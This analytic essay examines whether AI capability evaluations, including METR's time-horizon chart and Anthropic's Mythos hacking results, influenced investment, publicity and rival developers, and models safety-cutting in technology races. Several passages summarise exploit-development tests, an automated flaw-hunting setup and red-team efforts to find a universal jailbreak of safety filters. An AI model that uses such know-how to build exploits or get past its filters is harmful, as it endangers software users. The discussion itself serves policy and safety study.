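Roose compared the chart with Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of components on a computer chip kept doubling at a steady rate. METR's contributor thought the comparison was more worrying than it sounds, because Moore's law helped cause the progress it described. Moore himself said in 2000 that it had become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The industry had accepted a rate of progress, and each company invested enough to keep up because it knew it would fall behind if it moved more slowly. Carver Mead, who coined the name, had said in 1992 that the law was really about human activity and what people allow themselves to believe.

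If the time horizon works the same way, investors and developers come to expect a doubling by a certain date and spend whatever they think it will take to achieve it by then. A developer that neither trains on METR's tasks nor cares about its score would still spend this way if it believed its rivals would keep to the trend.

The simplest reply is that the chart was published after the models in its original trend were released, though it could still have influenced later models. If companies had merely kept to the published trend, horizons would have continued to double about every seven months, but they doubled much faster. Fear of rivals might have pushed companies to exceed that pace, but better training methods and the existing interest in long tasks explain the acceleration more easily.

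Another reply is that progress follows scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. One defender of the chart thought this made the trend more like physics than like Moore's law. This reply is weak because a scaling law can predict what a developer will get for ten times the computing power, but not when somebody will decide to buy it, and investors' expectations affect that decision.

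The METR researcher makes a better point, that chip makers can plan along a trend more easily than AI developers can. A developer can choose how much computing power to use and what tasks to train on, but it learns the model's horizon only when someone tests the model.

That reply applies less well to the people who build data centres. Like chip makers, they must commit money years ahead, and they need some idea of how useful AI will be when the building opens. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's share-offering document, reports that Anthropic alone had made commitments for computing power worth roughly $800 billion by October 2026. The chart's smooth line of rising ability could make such commitments easier to justify to a board or a bank. If the chart has had an effect like that of Moore's law, it is more likely to have been on these commitments than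 on developers' research plans. But builders can also look at a developer's orders from customers, which are closer to what they need to know.

Roose also mentioned Mary Meeker, a stock analyst whose slides on the growth of the internet moved markets during the dot-com boom. She is a closer match for METR than Moore, who ran a company that could make his forecast come true. Meeker, like METR, could only influence how other people invested.

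### How a weak measure can still persuade

Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, argued that the chart is too flawed to support any of the conclusions people draw from it. METR had about three successful human attempts for each of the main tasks. It recruited the participants mostly from its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. When METR tried the same approach on problems from its own code, its engineers, who knew the code, were 5 to 18 times as fast as the outsiders. On the messier half of the tasks in the original study, which are closer to real work, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time.

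If the human times were all too long by the largest of those factors, 18, a five-hour horizon would really be about 17 minutes. That would matter a lot to a manager who wanted to replace an engineer. For an investor extending the line as Sequoia did, it would delay every date by about 4.2 doublings, or just under two and a half years at the original pace. The century of work would still arrive before 2040. Some of Witkin's readers defended the chart this way, saying the growth rate matters, not the exact level.

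Witkin replied that the errors probably aren't the same for every task. Engineers with the right expertise might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, where there is little time to save. In that case, true growth would be slower than the chart shows, and correcting the chart would change its slope as well as its height.

The chart also leaves out cost, which matters more to investors than to people worried about catastrophe, because a model that can do a dangerous task at great expense may be a poor investment but still a serious security problem. If horizons triple in a year and the cost of running an agent on the longest tasks also triples, the agent still costs the same fraction of what a person would be paid for the work. If cost rises faster than horizons, the newest agents become less competitive with people even though they can complete longer tasks.

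Witkin was troubled that flawed research could persuade even experts by giving a popular belief "a sheen of rigor". If he is right, the chart is less useful as a warning but could attract just as much money, since investors act on what they believe. METR has been open about the flaws. Sydney Von Arx, a member of its technical staff, said people were reading too much into the graph, and the journalist Derek Thompson repeated her remark before explaining several myths about it. This openness has only partly helped, because people who repost a chart rarely include the caveats. However, investors who pay for abilities that don't arrive are likely to pull back later, so a chart that exaggerates progress could speed up spending for a while and then slow it down.

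### Separating the chart from the products

Roose, Grady and Huang, and METR's contributor all describe the chart's influence without measuring it. To measure it, someone would have to separate the chart's effect from the effects of products and revenue that were growing at the same time.

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* attributes the company's growth to business demand for its programming tools and, more recently, its cybersecurity model Mythos. A fourteenfold rise in sales would attract investors even without the chart. Heavy spending on AI also began long before the chart appeared. Thompson recounts that the largest technology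 companies put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure from late 2022 to 2025, while revenue lagged behind.

Investors can also put money in without accepting the chart's more dramatic implications. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a forum post critical of the chart, describes professional investors as split between those who see a bubble and those who expect useful but limited products, with only a small minority expecting human-level AI soon. If that is roughly right, most of the money came from people who expected to profit from product sales.

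Economists often estimate the effect of news with an event study, which compares a share price's movement just after an announcement with the movement expected given the rest of the market. This method works best when the news is a surprise and nothing else happens at the same time. METR's results are poorly suited to it. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, for instance, so investors could have tried the models or read the developers' own scores before METR published. Anthropic also had no daily share price to study until it sold shares to the public.

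Any jump in AI shares in November 2026 would have been hard to attribute to either METR's publications or Anthropic's stock market listing, because they came so close together. Anthropic's filing became public in late October, and on November 5 METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. When METR updated its chart on November 20, Newsroom America was already reporting that Anthropic had recently had a blockbuster IPO, its first sale of shares to the public. The effect of sales news is easier to trace. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic lost about 4% of its value on the news that its revenue had grown by "only" 45% in three months.

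Corrections to the chart would make a better test, because the numbers change while the products stay the same. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026 and later corrected a modelling error. If chip makers' shares moved after either change, investors would have been reacting to the chart itself. But software shares crashed within about two weeks of the January revision. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) described traders selling out of one industry after another for fear that AI would disrupt it next, just after a developer's blog post about the latest models had gone viral. A small effect from METR's revision would therefore be hard to detect in an event study. Investment memos written before a decision might be more informative, if they recorded both the evidence and how much the firm had already planned to spend.

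The step from money to ability allows at least a rough calculation. In a talk for the conference series AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker put the growth in a developer's computing power beside the growth in time horizons and pointed out how alike the lines look. Two rising lines don't prove that one causes the other, but suppose progress does follow spending. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were on course to raise their capital spending from $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026, according to the blog post *I was wrong about the AI bubble*. At that growth rate, a lasting increase of 1% would bring each level of spending forward by

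ln(1.01) / ln(725/410) ≈ 0.017 years,

or about six days. A lasting increase of 10% would bring it forward by two months, but 10% of $725 billion is an enormous sum to credit to one chart.

Even this may overstate the effect, because more money doesn't immediately produce more chips. Karma reports that demand had outrun supply and pushed up the price of Nvidia's chips, so some of any extra money would have gone into higher prices. Anthropic also had plenty of cash, since by Mowshowitz's account it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. The chart is more likely to have made a difference in 2025, when revenue was still far behind spending and investors had less other evidence. But METR also published a study that year finding that AI tools slowed programmers, which gave sceptics a reason to hold back.

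## Publicity from announcing that a model is dangerous

Unlike METR, which has no product to promote, a developer that announces a dangerous finding about its own model is also describing something it hopes to sell. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not offer to the public because it was too good at hacking. By the end of May, investors valued the company at two and a half times its February valuation. In June, Anthropic began selling a successor with safeguards to the public. Some critics concluded that the warning had been marketing.

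A finding of danger can advertise a product because the dangerous skill is often one that customers pay for. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of its tests, says that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. Anyone who believes the warning therefore also believes that Mythos is excellent at programming. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), likewise credits the hacking to strong coding and reasoning skills, then reports that the model had the highest scores yet on a variety of coding tests.

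Withholding a product can also make a company look confident in it, since a company that expects good sales loses money by waiting. But a company loses very little by waiting if its model is disappointing or if it lacks the computing power to serve more customers. Anthropic was somewhat short of computing power that spring. *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had told Fortune that growing demand was stretching its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Withholding a product is therefore weak evidence that it is good, though the evidence is stronger when outsiders can try it.

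OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in plausible English. Citing the risk of misuse, it first published only a small version, then larger ones in stages, and the full model that November. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thinks the caution was reasonable because OpenAI didn't know what would happen once anyone could produce text on demand, although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. He sees the Mythos decision as different because Anthropic had a specific danger in mind. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, sees the same routine in both cases. He points out that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 post.

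### The announcement and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it could damage the company's systems. This was the first time Anthropic had held such a review before letting its staff use a model widely. Fortune revealed the model's existence in March after a data leak, so some investors and customers knew about it before Anthropic announced it.

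The strongest evidence of danger concerned exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to make it do something its makers never intended, such as giving an attacker control of a computer. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, they graded the worst crash a model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later named this skill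 as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

The announcement gave more prominence to the flaws the model had found. Anthropic said there were thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to look for a security flaw. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and had a final copy check whether each report was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, in addition to a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

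Outsiders could check very little of this. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Carlini and colleagues would not describe the rest while attackers could still use them, which they admitted made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes, short codes computed from documents describing the flaws. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company already had that exact text in April. The hashes can't show that the flaws are serious before the documents are released, so Anthropic relied on contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model had.

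Anthropic launched a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. After the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote, five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models. The same announcement therefore publicised the model's danger, its price and the famous companies that wanted access.

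The news spread well beyond the security industry. Thomas Friedman put off a column on the war with Iran to write about Mythos in the New York Times, and called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign". He feared that every criminal, terrorist group and country could hack major infrastructure if the model became widely available. Anthropic said it was discussing the model's abilities with American officials. Some independent experts supported the restriction, including the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

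### The release in June

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. They are the same model under two names, as are the later 5.1 versions. Fable's filters pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. For either model, Anthropic charged $10 for every million tokens read and $50 for every million written, which was 60% below its price for Mythos Preview but double its price for Opus 4.8.

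Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in less than three months the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards.

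### The case that the warning was marketing

The day after the announcement, Marcus made a technical case against it in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He objected that Anthropic had made the Firefox test easier by turning off sandboxing, the protection that stops a compromised browser from reaching the rest of the computer. He also argued that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He felt that Anthropic had manipulated the public to some degree, though he accepted that the demonstration was a good reason to prepare.

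In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport also argued that earlier models already had this skill. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws researchers gave it. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws, some decades old, and it later used nearly the same words for Mythos. On CyberGym, a test that asks a model to trigger known flaws, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered solid but ordinary progress. He also cited an experiment in which all eight of the cheap, downloadable models tested found a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased. He concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them.

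After the June release, Marcus added that Anthropic had frightened the press, held quiet meetings in Washington, watched its valuation leap and then sold the model to anyone who could pay. He called the pattern since GPT-2 "scare, hype, release". In a report on a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration, 404 Media observed that many of the industry's harshest critics think warnings about AI help the companies by making them look more valuable and powerful.

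This case combines two claims, that the warning was exaggerated and that it was good for business. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. A company may profit from a true warning, perhaps more than from a false one, because customers can confirm it. An exaggerated warning may lead to regulation without any profit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in being believed, which is a good reason to check its results, but only checking them can show whether they were right.

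### How the warning held up

The British government's AI Security Institute was among the first outsiders to publish test results. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a person. Mythos Preview was the first model to take it over, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second network, which no model had taken over before, in 3 of 10.

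These results support Anthropic more than Friedman. But the simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, and actions that would set off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026), the most thorough review of the public evidence, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them about building exploits, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models equal, partly because they used results from an early version of Mythos and partly because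 both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests. Epoch AI considered CyberGym one of the tests on which scores were already near the maximum, so the 16.5-point gap between Mythos and Opus 4.6 that Newport called incremental understates the difference. Even on that test, Mythos failed about half as often as Opus 4.6.

Newport's sceptics were right that the Firefox test omitted some normal protections and used flaws that Opus had already found. But the test fairly compared the two models' ability to build exploits, since both started from the same flaws. Carlini and colleagues also reported that Mythos had written another browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped the sandbox.

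AISLE's experiment with cheap models is weaker evidence than it sounds. A reader of Newport's blog pointed out that AISLE had given the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints about what to look for. AISLE acknowledged in its report that the models would do no better, and perhaps worse, if they had to search a whole program. The reader added that a similar claim by the head of Hugging Face, which Newport had presented as a separate finding, came from the same experiment. Most of Anthropic's alarm was also about turning flaws into attacks, which is harder than recognising them.

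The sceptics had a stronger case on the discovery of flaws, which Anthropic had emphasized. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed and found them 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Many of these organisations were using Mythos, but Anthropic had just given them up to $100 million of free use, so part of the increase may have come from searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with an equal budget.

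The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in the code and reported four others that weren't real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools, but curl is an unusually hard case because so many people have checked it. Others reported more impressive results. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said the latest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of attack testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI thought Mythos's main advantage in this work was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered, which saves the people who check the reports a lot of time.

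In June Marcus also pointed out that the world had not ended. But Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, so the lack of a disaster doesn't show that the model was harmless. AI-assisted attacks did rise in autumn 2026. This fits Anthropic's April forecast that AI hacking skills would soon spread, but it doesn't show that Mythos itself was the danger. Anthropic still let only vetted users use the version with looser safeguards, and other developers' models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, had also become good at hacking by then.

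The June release was also less of a reversal than the critics suggested. Anthropic had written in April that it eventually wanted all its users to have models as capable as Mythos, once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. Bloomberg reported the June release under the headline *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic continued to restrict the other version, and in October it opened a programme through which security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access.

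The critics make a better argument when they object to the speed of the release. If Fable 5's filters fail, its users will have access to the model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell. Anthropic reported that outside hackers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past the filters. But it disclosed that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during brief testing. A company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to decide that its filters are ready, and outsiders had little time to disagree before the model went on sale.

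### What the publicity was worth

A funding round in February valued Anthropic at $380 billion. On April 15, eight days after the Mythos announcement, The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers* (2026) reported offers at more than twice that figure. The company closed its next round on May 28 at $965 billion, but its sales were rising even faster than its valuation. The table compares each valuation with annualised revenue, which is roughly a year's revenue at the current rate of sales. The February row uses revenue from the end of 2025, so the true ratio of valuation to revenue that month was probably lower.

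| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | $10 billion | 38 |
| Mid-April | $800 billion (offers) | $30 billion | 27 |
| Late May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |

The ratio of valuation to revenue was lower after the announcement than before it. This ratio usually falls as a young company grows, so Mythos might have kept it from falling further. But sales growth is more than enough to account for the higher valuation, and revenue had already tripled by early April, before the announcement could have contributed.

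Investors had also started to raise their estimates of Anthropic's value early. The American Bazaar reported in April that an exchange for private-company shares valued Anthropic at $688 billion, up 75% in three months. Most of that period came before April 7, although the March leak makes it hard to say when Mythos began to affect the price.

The announcement could also have raised revenue by persuading businesses to buy Anthropic's other products. Revenue grew from $4.8 billion in the first quarter to $11.5 billion in the second, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Sales of Mythos Preview itself can explain very little of this growth, because even if the partners had paid for all $100 million of their free use, that would have been less than 1% of the second quarter's revenue. If the publicity mattered, it mostly increased sales of Claude Code and other products that were growing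 quickly anyway. The Next Web credited some of the company's growth to Mythos, but the quarterly totals can't show how many customers chose Claude because of it.

When Anthropic announced its May funding round, the company and the investors it quoted talked about adoption, revenue and technical progress, and didn't mention Mythos or any danger. Nolan listed Mythos as one reason for the company's momentum, alongside new consumers and business use of Claude Code. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic played down the dangers of AI "quite a lot" in its share-offering document and tried to sound like a normal company. Executives who thought danger impressed investors would probably have emphasized it there, though investors may respond differently to a powerful hacking tool than to talk of human extinction.

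Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended such warnings by arguing that they are not the main reason the public dislikes AI. In remarks that Willison (2026) posted in August, he blamed a long decline in trust in companies, governments and the technology industry, and said a glitzy, upbeat marketing campaign would not win it back. This doesn't quite answer the critics, because a warning could make the public more hostile to AI and still make businesses and investors more eager to buy.

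Experimenters could test that directly by randomly assigning business buyers to read one of three announcements with identical coding scores. The first would be an ordinary launch, the second would add the hacking results, and the third would also say the company was withholding the model. Comparing what each group would pay for the company's other products would show how much of the appeal comes from the danger and how much from the withholding.

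Being known for a dangerous model also has costs. Three days after the June release, the American government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It restored access on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce. A company that warns officials about its own model probably makes such intervention more likely, though the government might have acted anyway after its own tests.

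Whether the dangerous capability evaluations backfired here depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. It would probably have launched Mythos in April as the world's strongest programming model, with the coding scores as the headline, and sold as much access as its computing power allowed. That would also have brought publicity, along with revenue from ordinary customers two months sooner. The hacking results increased the publicity, but they also led Anthropic to limit its most capable model to a few dozen organisations and give them much of their use for free.

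## What rival developers and states learn from results

Anthropic wrote its April warning about Mythos for people who defend computer systems, but companies and governments that might build a similar model could also read it. A rival can learn from a published result that a capability is achievable, which helps it decide whether to pursue that capability. It can also learn how far behind it is, which may affect how fast it works and how many precautions it skips.

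### Learning that something can be done

Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) explains why the bare fact that the bomb could be built was such an important secret. Early estimates of the uranium needed ranged from a pound or two to 44 tons, and governments couldn't tell whether the work would take years or decades. A government that spent too little would lose the money and have no weapon. Knowing that a bomb could be built removed much of that risk. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, and again immediately after Hiroshima showed that a bomb could be built.

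Rivals can sometimes learn from what is withheld. In 1940, Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known physicists had stopped publishing in journals. In August 1945, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account that set out what scientists could discuss. The first edition mentioned reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that can shut a reactor down, but the second left it out. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and realised that the problem mattered. A developer that cuts one passage from an otherwise full report runs a similar risk.

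Publication didn't always inform anyone, though. Papers on reactor materials and the element neptunium came out in prominent journals, but the countries that would have gained most from them didn't notice. Even allies could miss a result. Britain sent the Americans a report on its latest bomb work, and the head of the American programme filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied.

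AI developers watch each other much more closely than that. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. The rumours concerned mathematics, not a dangerous capability, but the episode shows how little information can prompt a developer to act. Pointing an existing model at a new problem is also far cheaper than building a uranium plant, so a developer can act on weak evidence.

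Mythos Preview revealed less to rivals than Hiroshima did. Rivals already knew that models could exploit some software flaws. They learned that strong hacking ability had arrived some months early, through general progress in programming. They had little to change in response, because they were already training their own models to program.

### A model of the race

A rival that already knows a capability is possible may still learn from published results how close it is to the leader. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, used game theory to study when that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. In their model, two states race to build a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both.

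Each side has a capability *x*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The chance that side *i* beats side *j* is

P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a side wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 88% if *m* is 20.

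Only the winner uses the technology. It works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0 to both sides. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − η, where η is enmity. Near zero, a side hardly minds who wins, and at 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each side's expected payoff is therefore

uᵢ = sᵢ · P(i wins) + (1 − η) · sⱼ · P(j wins)

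A side that cuts safety is more likely to win, but winning is then worth less. In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own level of safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model under three conditions. In the first, neither side knows any capability, including its own. In the second, private information, each side knows only its own capability. In the third, public information, each side knows both. A developer that tests its own AI system and keeps the result private moves toward private information, and developers that all publish their results move toward public information.

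Publishing results can encourage caution or discourage it, depending on how close the sides are in capability. If they are far apart, the weaker side sees that cutting corners won't win the race, and the stronger side can be careful and still win. If they are close, each side sees that a small sacrifice of safety could decide the outcome, so both end up sacrificing a lot. When results stay private, each side can judge only by its own strength. A strong side is careful because it expects to win, while a weak side takes risks with safety, even when it has no hope of catching its rival.

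Decisiveness (*m*) determines which effect is larger. With μ = 1.44 and enmity (η) at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information when *m* was below about 6 and riskier above it. The case of two equal sides that know they are equal shows why. Solving the model for them gives each a safety level of 2/(*m*η), with a maximum of 1. At the same enmity, they take full precautions until *m* passes about 2.2, but their safety falls to 37% at *m* = 6 and 11% at *m* = 20.

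### When the better performer always wins

If *m* grows without limit, the side with the higher performance is certain to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analysed this case in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and it is simple enough to work out by hand.

Suppose both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard has to drop to *s* − Δ to match its performance. Winning at that level is worth *s* − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)*s*. The laggard has no reason to challenge as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − η)*s*, which means *s* can be at most Δ/η. The leader therefore chooses

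s = min(1, Δ/η)

With η = 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.11, so the chance of disaster is 89%. With a gap of 0.45, the chance is 50%, and with a gap of 0.9 or more, the leader takes full precautions.

If each side knows only its own capability, it chooses min(1, *x*/(1 + η)) instead. The more capable side still wins, but its level of caution depends on its own capability, not on the gap between the two sides. The table compares the chance of disaster for three invented pairs of rivals, again with η = 0.9.

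| Capabilities of the two sides | Results private | Results public |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.4 | 0% | 89% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 21% | 0% |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 68% | 89% |

Averaging over all possible pairs gives the overall risk. When μ is at least 1 + η, the results are

public risk = η/μ − η²/(3μ²)

private risk = (1 + η)²/(3μ²)

For μ = 3 and η = 0.9, making results public roughly doubles the chance of disaster, from about 13% to 27%. When results are public, the danger arises if the two rivals are close in capability, and the chance of that falls roughly in proportion to 1/μ. When results are private, a disaster requires both rivals to be weak, and the chance of that falls with 1/μ². If neither rival knew even its own capability, both would take full precautions at these values of μ and η, and there would be no disaster.

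The two formulas imply that public results are riskier than private ones when μ > ((1 + η)² + η²)/(3η). Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with a cube in place of the first square, but the strategies in both papers lead to a square. At μ = 2.5 and η = 0.9, the printed condition implies that private results are riskier, but direct calculation gives a risk of 32% for public results and 19% for private ones.

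The same calculation at μ = 1.44, the value behind the threshold of 6, gives a tie at about 49.5%. Those settings are very close to the border between the two outcomes in a fully decisive race, so we can't simply apply a threshold of 6 to AI. Nobody has measured μ, η or *m* for AI companies.

Armstrong and colleagues drew a gloomier conclusion from their version, which they called a curse of too much information, although they noted that public results could be safer when enmity was low and capability mattered little. In an online summary of the later paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager objected that leading AI labs regularly published capability results and still invested heavily in safety, which the earlier model didn't predict. They thought this was because AI research is uncertain enough that cutting corners isn't worthwhile. They also warned against relying too much on any single model,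 including their own.

### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate each combination of large or small gap and public or private information with a case from the Cold War. The most relevant here is the 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress and gave America's own programme low priority. When the launch showed him how far along the Soviets were, he made the delayed American project a priority, and the United States had a satellite in orbit four months later. The Americans already knew that a satellite was possible, but changed course because they learned that they were narrowly behind.

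The missile gap shows that a state that has to guess at a rival's strength can overestimate it and rush to catch up. Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up the race. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that an honest and credible account of Soviet strength might have prevented the race.

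That may be right about the first few years, but the United States kept building missiles long after it knew it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Under the model, the two sides would compete less at that point. The number of missiles is also a poor measure of how many precautions a country skipped to get them.

South Africa is the example of a state that avoided a race by hiding its progress. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without prompting its rivals to do the same. But it was never close to the superpowers in nuclear capability, so its case is weak evidence of what near equals would do. The last example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries that know they are far behind don't try to catch up. Knowing they are behind is only one of their reasons, because they also receive peaceful nuclear technology for not building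 weapons and risk retaliation if they do.

These cases make the mechanism believable without showing how often it operates, because the paper chose them to illustrate the model.

### How well the model fits AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and when people are confident of quick progress. Both are true of frontier AI in 2026, which suggests that publishing results could now be riskier than in 2023. But several companies sell capable models at the same time, and none has yet won decisively. A company that expects to stay in business after losing a lead has less reason to take risks.

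Beliefs about how decisive a lead would be matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may add to the danger. METR's time horizon chart could do some harm this way. Even if no company learned its own position from it, managers might infer from its smooth line that a lead of a few months would reliably help them win.

Real evaluations give much noisier information than the publicly known capabilities in the model. METR's confidence intervals are so wide that a rival with a similar AI system often couldn't tell who was ahead. This probably reduces the danger between near equals, since they can't confirm that they are close. But it also allows mistakes like the missile gap, particularly if a company publishes only its most impressive scores.

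Developers can also try each other's products, so the model fits the announcement of the unreleased Mythos Preview better than it fits METR's tests of AI systems anyone could buy.

There are also more than two developers. The fully decisive version extends to any number of them, and at μ = 3 and η = 0.9 its strategies give these risks:

| Number of rivals | Results private | Results public |
|---|---|---|
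| 2 | 13% | 27% |
| 3 | 20% | 37% |
| 5 | 46% | 51% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous whether or not capabilities are published, but publication makes less difference as their number grows. With five rivals, even fairly strong developers who know only their own capability cut corners, because one of the other four may well be stronger.

The model may also understate the risk when one rival is far behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another analysis of risky technology races, finds that a laggard waits to catch up before using a dangerous technology only if the rivals are moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related result in which a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high. A state that feared domination by the winner might gamble because it was far behind.

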